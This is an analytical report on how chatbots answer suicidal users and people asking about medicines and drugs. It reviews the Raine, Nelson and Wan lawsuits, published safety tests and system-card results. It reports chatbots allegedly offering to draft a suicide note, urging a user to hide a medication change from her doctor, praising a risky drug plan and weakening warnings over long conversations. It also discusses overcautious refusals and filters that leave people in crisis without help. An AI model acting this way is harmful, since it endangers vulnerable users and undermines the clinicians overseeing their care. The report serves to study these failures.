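State lawsuits over consumer deception largely avoid the hardest question in the Raine case, which is whether the chatbot caused his death. A state normally has to prove that a company's claims were misleading, not that they led to a particular death. Records of what OpenAI's tests and classifiers had shown would therefore matter more than any one teenager's state of mind. If the company described its safeguards as reliable while knowing that they weakened in long conversations, a state could win even if every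 family lost on causation.

### The dispute over causation

OpenAI said in its answer that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts. *OpenAI Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safety Before Fatal Suicide Case* reports that the company also cited medication that may have made those thoughts worse. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also argued that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. Edelson replied that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

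OpenAI could still be liable even though Raine had earlier suicidal thoughts. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be several such factors. Many people have suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them, and encouragement may do the most harm to people already at risk. The history does weaken the family's case somewhat, because the greater the danger was before September 2024, the harder it is to show that ChatGPT made the difference.

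The logs can show what Adam and the chatbot wrote and when, whether the chatbot gave him information he did not already have, and whether he changed his plans after a reply. The exchange about leaving evidence in his room is stronger evidence of influence than the total number of messages about suicide, because it records something he said he wanted to do, the chatbot's advice against it and, if the family is right that nobody found out, the result.

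Adam's messages to ChatGPT are less reliable about his life offline. OpenAI relies on what he told the chatbot for its claims that he had been suicidal for years and had asked other people for help. He may have been right about both, but a depressed teenager can mistake a distracted parent for an indifferent one, and people sometimes write things to a chatbot to see how it responds. OpenAI also says that he found information about suicide elsewhere, which his messages may mention but cannot fully document.

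A court would therefore need the complete transcripts, Adam's medical records, the history on his devices and testimony from people who knew him. OpenAI's engineers could rerun the last conversations many times on the same version of GPT-4o, with and without a rule that interrupted the conversation after repeated flags. The experiment could show how often a safer system would have answered differently, but psychiatrists would have to give their opinions on how Adam would have responded.

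An epidemiologist would first ask whether people who use ChatGPT in this way die by suicide more often than similar people who do not. The number of users who have died does not answer this, because some would have died by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week would die by suicide in a year. ChatGPT might also prevent some suicides, as some Replika users believed their chatbot had done in their case.

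Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people would be misleading, because distress can lead someone to use a chatbot more. Researchers could instead check whether each person's conversations in the days before a suicide attempt differed from those in earlier weeks. This rules out lasting differences between people, such as a family history of depression, as an explanation, but not a sudden crisis that causes both the attempt and the heavier use. A stronger design would be for OpenAI to introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its users first, so that researchers could compare emergency visits or suicide attempts in the two groups. They would need an enormous number of users and access to health records.

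Even a good study would not decide an individual case. Suppose that a certain kind of use multiplies the risk of suicide by R. The share of deaths among those users that would not otherwise have happened is then

(R − 1) / R

If the risk rises by half, R is 1.5 and the share is one third. The share exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. A 50% rise would be a serious danger to the public, but a civil claimant has to show that something is more likely than not, so statistics alone would not prove any one family's claim. The Raines would also need evidence about Adam himself, above all the replies he received when he wrote that he wanted someone to stop him.

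## Tests of how chatbots answer suicidal users

The logs in the Raine case cover only one teenager's conversations with one version of ChatGPT. To learn how often chatbots reply badly to suicidal people, and whether newer models do better, researchers send models messages from imaginary people in distress and grade the replies. The simplest tests use single questions. Others follow a fixed script over many messages, use a second language model to play the user, or have a new model take over a real conversation partway through. The choice of method matters because the same model can do almost perfectly on one test and fail most of another.

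### Single questions

McBain and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI. They put 30 questions about suicide to each chatbot, 100 times per question, and recorded whether it answered directly. Clinicians had sorted the questions by risk, from very low to very high. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports good results at the extremes. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. But ChatGPT gave direct answers to questions one level below very high risk 78% of the time, according to 404 Media.

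With 100 repetitions, chance has little effect on these percentages, but counting direct answers is a crude measure. A chatbot that declines a question gets the same score whether it then asks if the user is safe or ends the conversation. The models McBain and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o mini, are also long out of date.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), Moore and colleagues sent models messages that described symptoms or recent events. Some ended with a question that would be harmless in other circumstances. In one, a person who had just lost a job asked for a fact that could help someone end their life. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the models replied inappropriately to at least 20% of the messages on average, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists. The models, including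 larger and newer ones, also expressed stigma towards people with mental illnesses. Few later studies include a comparison with therapists, which is useful because it shows that trained people sometimes fail such tests too.

Models respond less well to hints of suicidal thoughts than to explicit statements. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

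### Scripted conversations

People often reveal distress gradually, while asking for help with something else. Peart and colleagues tested this with three support workers from a community mental health service in London. They wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as cooking pasta or replying to a friend. They then inserted five remarks that were worrying only in combination, for example that the user was sleeping badly, had little appetite and was avoiding people. One version had all five remarks in the last message, and the other had one in every fifth message. They used nine sets of remarks, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three levels of severity.

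Two of the support workers decided in advance how strongly a chatbot should respond to each set. At a minimum, they expected a gentle suggestion to seek support. For the most severe cases, they wanted the chatbot to deal with the danger before the task. The team ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026.

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested at least some support, remarks spread out |
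|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The surrounding conversation was identical, so the drop between the first two columns is good evidence that spreading the remarks out weakened the replies. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues found a similar drop, but its single combined message also included an instruction to consider everything the user had said, which may have improved the replies.

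The absolute scores depend on a demanding standard, which a gentle suggestion did not meet in eight of the nine scenarios. This is why GPT-5.5 offered some support in 71% of the spread-out conversations but met the standard in only 3%. The team also graded only the last reply, so a chatbot that had recommended a doctor five messages earlier got no credit. Another Claude model did the grading, which could have favoured Claude, although one researcher marked 80 replies without knowing which version of the conversation they came from and agreed closely with the model's grades.

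None of the remarks mentioned a plan to die, so the study measures how models respond to early warning signs. Peart and colleagues tested the models without a system prompt and without the classifiers and memory that a product like ChatGPT adds. The results are therefore most relevant to a business that builds a chatbot on one of these models without adding safeguards.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, concentrated on open crises. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most of them with three messages from the user. For each conversation they also approved a list of about ten things a good final reply should do, each weighted by its importance in that situation. Three language models judged which items a reply satisfied, and its score was

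score = weight of the items satisfied / total weight of the items

Of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%. The median was 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. Reference replies that the clinicians prepared scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could consult the lists while preparing them.

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model satisfied 94.5% of the items about harmful content but only 46% of those about calming the situation. Of the replies that fully recognised the crisis, 35.3% omitted at least one recommended step towards outside help. Rein and colleagues read 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still contained some route to a human being. The more common problem was that the advice was too general or left out a step that the clinicians thought important for that imaginary user.

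Muse Spark ranked first, but its replies were more than twice as long as the median model's, and it fell to seventh after an adjustment for length. The adjustment may penalize long replies too much, since a safety plan takes up space, but a frightened person may not read 700 words. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall opinion of a reply, so a score of 71% does not mean that 71% of replies were adequate.

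### Simulated users

In a fixed script, the user's next message is the same whatever the chatbot writes, so it may not answer a question the chatbot has just asked. Some researchers therefore have a second language model play the user. For the VERA-MH benchmark, clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the person talked about it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes 90 conversations of up to 20 turns between these simulated users and three chatbots. Clinicians who graded the conversations agreed with one another fairly well but had mixed opinions of how realistic the simulated users were.

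The main weakness of this method is that simulated users can be unrealistic. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which compares simulated patients with depressed people, reports that how researchers set up a simulation can matter more than how powerful the model is, and that smaller models sometimes write more like real patients. A simulated user who states the problem clearly and answers every question will make a chatbot look safer than it is.

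Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make these users more realistic, it used anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found by scanning their own users' chats. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some provided the text and suggested seeking support in the same reply. If the complaint in the Raine case is accurate, ChatGPT's offer to draft a suicide note was a failure of this kind.

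Mpathic's clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, and the six models they tested also generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios. In a study of simulated teenagers in crisis, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer the user to suitable help in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots did worse on all five of the study's measures, as Science News reports in *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

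A single grade for a long conversation can hide a serious failure. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) normally gives a chatbot the top grade for recognising risk if it responds adequately to at least 60% of the messages that show it, even if it misses the rest. Missing a message about planning or attempting suicide lowers the grade, but not to a fail.

### Replays of real conversations

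Replay tests use real conversations instead of invented users. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, takes real conversations about suicide or self-harm and has a newer model write the next reply. OpenAI runs similar tests before a release and says they typically use very long conversations in which an earlier model behaved badly. Such tests show whether a model can rescue a conversation that has gone wrong, but not whether the new model would have let it go wrong. The real users never saw the new replies, so how they would have responded is unknown.

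Real transcripts are also hard to obtain. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a replay test from 589 conversation histories, but from only 18 people, and the test is mainly about delusions. According to 404 Media, another 2026 study of delusions found that the safer models became more cautious as a conversation went on. The weakening of safeguards in long conversations, which OpenAI admitted in 2025, is therefore not inevitable.

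### From a failure rate to a number of bad replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) indicates how many people such failures could affect. It estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Both figures are uncertain because a classifier that catches most of these rare conversations also flags many harmless ones.

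OpenAI published the estimate with results for an update to GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy rose from 77% to 91%. In real use, replies that fell short of the policy became an estimated 65% less common. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. These are all OpenAI's own measurements, but they used different methods and all showed improvement.

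To turn such a rate into a number of replies, one can multiply:

expected bad replies = number of conversations × failure rate

If 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and 0.15% of them have one such conversation, that makes 1.35 million conversations a week. At the 9% failure rate in OpenAI's test, about 120,000 of them would get a bad reply. This assumes that the share of users has not changed since October 2025, that each conversation has one reply that matters, and that real conversations are as difficult as the test. The last assumption is almost certainly wrong, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. A failure rate of 1% would give 13,500 bad replies a week, and 0.1% would give 1,350.

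"Bad" here means that a reply broke OpenAI's policy. The violation could be a missing helpline number or something much worse. Even so, the calculation is a reason not to judge a chatbot with so many users only by its percentage of bad replies. The failures may also be concentrated among the people who talk to it most, so that fewer people would receive bad replies but some would receive many.

### What the newest system cards report

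OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives safety results for the model, reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. This is close to the weakness that Peart and colleagues found in GPT-5.5, so their result may not hold for Astra. OpenAI also tested Astra with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. Such a safeguard might have helped Adam Raine, whose messages about suicide were spread over many chats.

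Anthropic's models have not improved steadily. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1, according to Peart and colleagues. But in its card for the later Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that replies about suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. It largely corrected this by changing the system prompt of its website, claude.ai. In September 2026, Anthropic reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 across its general safety tests and again found that the website's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests.

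A developer that uses Claude through Anthropic's API writes its own system prompt, so it cannot assume its chatbot has the protection Anthropic added to claude.ai. It would need to write similar instructions and test them.

Google's documents are harder to compare. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the previous model's card for the company's approach to safety evaluation.

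### Rerouting and crisis-line messages

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. The company said this model applied its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Rerouting can work only if a classifier detects the distress. OpenAI's estimated 65% improvement followed both new safeguards and a better model, so rerouting's contribution is unclear.

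Since April 2026, Google's Gemini has responded to signs of a suicidal crisis with a card that lets the user call, text or chat with a helpline at one touch. The card stays visible for the rest of the conversation (Health Tech World, *Google quietly updates Gemini’s crisis response as lawsuits mount*, 2026). Some evidence supports keeping it visible. In 21% of the multi-message conversations that Rein and colleagues reread, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of its final reply. A permanent card would have solved that problem, provided the software had displayed it in the first place. One health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts (Moen, *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, 2026).

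As in Zane Shamblin's case, a helpline number does not make the rest of a reply safe, so a test should not pass a chatbot merely for mentioning one. None of these studies measured how many users called a helpline or whether calling helped them.

### Protections for teenagers and alerts to other people

ChatGPT now applies stricter rules when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Astra's training included these rules, which cover subjects including self-harm, eating disorders and romantic role-play. ChatGPT also hides some sensitive content, encourages teenagers to take breaks and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for teenagers. But OpenAI ran those tests with the protections for minors already switched on, so they did not measure how often age prediction misclassifies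 a teenager as an adult. A teenager misclassified this way would not get the stricter rules.

OpenAI also announced in 2025 that users would be able to add trusted contacts. Alerting a trusted contact or parent has an advantage over giving the user a helpline number because the user doesn't have to make a call. Adam Raine allegedly told ChatGPT that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plan, and an alert could have made someone aware of it.

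Because few users are planning suicide, most alerts can be false even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the people who are planning suicide and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of a million users are planning suicide, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 wrongly, so about one alert in eight would be right. Each false alert could reveal a private conversation to a parent or partner, and someone who is being abused at home might be in more danger afterwards. An adult who chose who would be alerted has at least agreed to this risk. A company can reduce false alerts by having trained staff check them first, but then strangers read the conversations.

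Human assessments of suicide risk are also fallible. Peart and colleagues cite a British analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

### When caution drives people away

Many early safety tests rewarded refusals. Rein and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for someone in crisis, who needs a substantive reply, and they cite research showing that inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. One of the services they tested returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter, and a test that counted refusals would have recorded these as successes. The service failed to reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

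A chatbot can also err by responding too strongly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that in a study of cases involving American veterans, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every one, however low the risk. A person who expects that response may decide not to mention suicide again. Studies of human care support this concern, since some women who had suffered domestic abuse said they stopped seeking help after a doctor was dismissive or judgemental.

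For many people a chatbot is also the easiest help to get. In a survey for the charity Mental Health UK in late 2025, 37% of 2,000 British adults had used one to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of these users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide. Like the Replika users' reports, these are personal judgements, but they suggest that many users would lose help they value if a chatbot refused to discuss despair.

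Recent models refuse less often. OpenAI reports that Astra gives fewer unnecessary refusals and judgemental warnings than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles harmful requests more safely. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models, although some of its answers are too long and detailed when a user is trying to reduce the risk of something dangerous. These results suggest that developers can reduce needless refusals and unsafe answers at the same time, at least on their own tests.

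The ideal reply is harder to define. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some gave priority to safety and others to keeping the person talking or to cultural context. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study agreed more closely, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they were applying detailed rules that settled in advance some of the questions on which clinicians differ.

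The updated GPT-5's score of 91% measures how closely the model followed OpenAI's own policy. It cannot be read as the share of its replies that clinicians in general would want, because OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the replies they judged. A company that put more weight on keeping people talking could score the same replies differently.

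## Chatbot advice on medicines and drugs

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a recreational drug usually has a practical aim, such as getting rid of a side effect or avoiding an overdose. Chatbots are good at helping with such aims, but they may keep helping when the aim is unsafe. Of three people who relied on ChatGPT for such advice, one spent three weeks in hospital and two died. Doctors documented the hospital case. A newspaper read the chat records for one of the deaths, and the account of the other rests mainly on a complaint.

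### Bromide in place of salt

A 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him against his will. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he had bromide poisoning, or bromism, which can cause psychosis. A blood test had shown far too much chloride, but bromide, a related chemical, can register as chloride on this test. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromism was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

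As he recovered, the man said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had instead used sodium bromide obtained online. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride.

Laboratory measurements provide excellent evidence that the man was poisoned, but the evidence about ChatGPT's part is much weaker. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they suspect it described a substitution for some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The response noted that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may have worded his question differently, and his experiment was his own idea.

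OpenAI referred a reporter to its terms, which state that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

### Sam Nelson's chat records

Sam Nelson, a student in California, died on 31 May 2025, aged 19, after taking alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a widely sold herbal drug. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) quotes at length from 18 months of his ChatGPT conversations, which his mother gave to reporters. The reporters could read each quotation in context, so the quotations are better evidence than extracts chosen by a plaintiff's lawyers.

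In November 2023 Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would have a strong effect, and explained that he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused to answer and suggested he consult a health professional. Nelson replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

By 2025 ChatGPT was answering his questions about drugs. In February he asked whether it was safe to combine a high dose of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT told him it was not. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific instructions. Another time, he was taking cough medicine to hallucinate and thought of taking more the next time. ChatGPT called this "a rational and focused plan".

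Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to tell ChatGPT that Nelson had taken an enormous overdose of Xanax. ChatGPT correctly called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help, but its replies became more accommodating as the conversation went on for ten hours. Nelson, who by then seems to have mixed Xanax with kratom, asked whether the combination could blur his vision. He added that he did not want to hear about the dangers because "I don't want to worry". ChatGPT told him that the drugs could be depressing his nervous system, but also that what he felt was normal and would probably wear off. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers, since both drugs can slow breathing until it stops.

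On the night of his death, Nelson asked whether Xanax could relieve nausea caused by kratom. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants, such as alcohol. It then suggested a dose and offered further help if he still felt sick. Nelson had been drinking, so SFGATE concludes he did not follow the advice. Smolin said he would never recommend any dose of Xanax to someone using kratom, so the advice would have been unsafe for a sober person too.

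His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. One of their lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had recommended the drugs "without offering even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal", according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. The chat records show that ChatGPT did call the mix dangerous, so the claim holds only if the warning had to say "fatal". The warning may have made the reply more misleading, because an amount suggested after a warning seems to account for the danger.

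The published records do not establish whether Nelson took Xanax because of that reply, how much he took, or why ChatGPT stopped refusing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged (PPC Land, *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son*, 2026). But Nelson had also learned to rephrase his questions, and ChatGPT's memory of his earlier conversations had filled up. Putting the same questions to each version of the model, with and without those memories, could separate these explanations. OpenAI would probably have to run that test, since it told Bloomberg Law that the version Nelson used is no longer available (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

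### Bowen Wan's epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. In 2025 she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). She died in February 2026 at 31, and her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 27 October.

EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarises the complaint. Amazon had told Wan that it was eliminating her job, and she allegedly worried that lamotrigine was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. In January, GPT-4o allegedly drew up a plan to reduce her dose to zero. ChatGPT also allegedly advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment later that month and praised her for declining a blood test that would have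 measured her lamotrigine level.

If these allegations are accurate, the advice about the appointment is worse than the plan itself, because the appointment and the blood test were two chances for a clinician to discover what she was doing. ChatGPT allegedly argued against disclosure in Adam Raine's case too.

The medical examiner attributed the death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis for people with epilepsy whose deaths have no other evident cause. The complaint also reports that the lamotrigine in her blood was well below the laboratory's range. This supports the claim that she had largely stopped taking it, but it does not prove that stopping killed her. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of such a death, but people who take their medicine also die this way.

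An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after she died. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents also allege ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

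### How helpful answers became dangerous

In all three cases, ChatGPT seems to have accepted the user's aim and worked towards it. The man with bromism wanted a substitute for chloride, Nelson wanted to stop feeling sick, and Wan allegedly wanted to speak more fluently. A clinician would first have asked what the substitute was for, what else Nelson had taken that night, or how bad Wan's seizures had been before she started lamotrigine.

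This kind of error is harder to catch than a plain factual one, such as an outdated tax rate, which anyone can correct by looking up the right figure. Bromide can replace chloride for some chemical purposes, so a fact-checker might have approved the statement that the man remembered. The American label for lamotrigine warns against stopping suddenly and calls for reducing the dose in stages. Wan's alleged plan did that, so someone comparing it with the label might have found nothing wrong. But only someone who knew her medical history could have judged whether she should stop taking the drug at all. Similarly, Tessa's weight-loss tips were ordinary advice given to the wrong people.

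A step-by-step plan from a chatbot may also make it easier to act on a risky wish. A person who wants to stop a medicine but does not know how has a reason to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and no longer has that reason once a chatbot has supplied the steps. This is an inference from a few cases, and nobody seems to have measured how much difference a written plan makes.

There is better evidence that models are weak at asking questions. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with eight human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the experts on how appropriate their proposed treatment was (3.48 against 2.96), but the best model scored lower than the experts on the professionalism of its interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). A model with this profile would do well when given all the relevant facts but badly when it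 had to ask for them.

### How often health answers are unsafe

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions to each of four chatbots: Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama. The questions asked for advice on general medicine, women's health and children's health, and physicians judged the 888 answers. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers, the lowest rate of the four, and in 43.2% of Llama's, the highest. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and about 13% of those from Llama and GPT-4o.

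These rates correspond to about 11 to 29 unsafe answers per chatbot. They don't measure injuries, since a patient may ignore a bad answer or check it with someone. The physicians judged answers to single questions, so the rates may miss the kind of failure in Nelson's records, where a conversation gets worse over several hours.

A larger study tested what happens when ordinary people use a chatbot to decide what to do about symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in Britain and used ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain during pregnancy. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and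 choose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group was better at identifying conditions than the people with a chatbot, and the two groups were about equal at choosing what to do. In a summary of their work, Bean and colleagues tell the public that online searches or their own judgement would serve them better than a chatbot. That advice is fair only for identifying a condition.

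The large gap between the two rows shows that the models' medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often left out important details or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information. Participants also had to pick out the useful suggestion from several. Results with simulated patients did not predict how well real people would do.

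The participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The models are also out of date, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that newer ones are much better. On a set of realistic health conversations, the version of ChatGPT that Nelson used scored 32%, and a newer model released in August 2025 scored just under 70%, according to SFGATE. On a harder set, Nelson's version scored 0%. Each score is the percentage of available points a model earned under criteria that physicians wrote, with deductions for bad content. The scores measure the model's replies but not what people do after reading them, so Bean and colleagues' result still needs repeating with current models.

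### Tests of emergency triage

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT meant for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues soon tested its triage, meaning how it decides how urgently someone needs care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote 60 scenarios, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's background, producing 960 answers.

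ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, but across all the emergencies, 52% of its answers recommended care that was not urgent enough. It told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or with failing breathing, to see a doctor within a day or two when they needed to go to an emergency department immediately. In borderline cases, its advice tended to become less urgent when the scenario mentioned a relative or friend who played down the symptoms. This resembles its response to Nelson's wish not to worry, because in both cases the wording of the request made the danger seem smaller.

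The 52% figure is less reliable than the total of 960 answers suggests, because only some of the scenarios were emergencies and the 16 versions of one scenario are not independent cases. The format of the test may also have lowered the scores. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026), Fraile Navarro and colleagues object that the original test made the chatbot choose one of four letters and discouraged it from asking questions. They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios. Accuracy was about six percentage points higher when the messages resembled those of real patients, and some models that had picked the wrong letter recommended emergency care when they could answer in their own words.

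This criticism weakens the case against the models' medical knowledge, but it does not clear ChatGPT Health, which was not one of the five models. The replication also used messages that researchers had written, whereas participants in the British study often left out the crucial detail. Another lawsuit may eventually provide some evidence from a real case. In it, a former pastor alleges that ChatGPT steered him away from hospital while he had blood clots in both lungs, according to Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*.

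### What people gain from asking

About a third of American adults used a chatbot for information about physical health in the past year, according to a 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation. Many of them presumably wanted something simple, such as the meaning of a test result. Even in Draelos and colleagues' study, the physicians judged most answers safe. For someone who has no doctor or cannot afford one, the alternative to a chatbot may be a web forum or nothing. The World Health Organization estimates that more than four billion people lack full access to essential health services.

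Sam Altman has said that people often write to OpenAI about illnesses they solved after ChatGPT told them which test to ask their doctor for. These anecdotes come from a company that benefits from them, but they are plausible, given how often the models in the British study could name the right condition. Unlike in Wan's alleged plan, a doctor in these stories still orders the test and interprets the result, so a wrong suggestion would usually do little harm.

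The evidence of benefit is firmer when a clinician collects the facts. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where an OpenAI model reviewed some clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the model. OpenAI helped run the study, and the result may not apply to patients who consult a chatbot without a clinician.

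### Questions, refusals and referrals

The easiest fix is for the chatbot to ask for missing facts. One question about what the chloride substitute was for would probably have exposed the danger. In Nelson's last conversation, ChatGPT did identify the crucial fact, whether he had taken alcohol or another depressant. But it made this a condition in its answer and left a drowsy, intoxicated teenager to apply it. It should have asked first, and it should not have given an amount whatever his answer was, because the kratom alone made Xanax unsafe.

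Questions help less when users hide the truth or do not know it. Nelson sometimes pretended to be just curious. People who only want to know whether to take a tablet with food will also stop using a chatbot that asks ten questions before every answer. A developer can reserve the questions for requests where a wrong assumption could be dangerous, such as those about combining drugs, swallowing a chemical or stopping a prescribed medicine.

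In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacist supplied a medicine that was dangerous for a customer even though the pharmacy's computer held a record of her allergy. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with such information has a duty to warn the patient or call the doctor. Similarly, when a user has just told a chatbot about one drug, the chatbot has the information it needs to warn about another.

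A second fix is for the chatbot to refuse to plan withdrawal from a prescribed medicine unless a prescriber is involved. This rule would have applied to Wan's alleged request, but not to the other two cases. The chatbot could have explained why stopping an epilepsy medicine is dangerous and helped her write to her doctor about her speech. A chatbot cannot verify a user's claim that a doctor has approved the change, but it can explain the doctor's written instructions without writing its own. It should also never advise a patient to hide a change of medicine from a doctor, and a developer could test for that separately.

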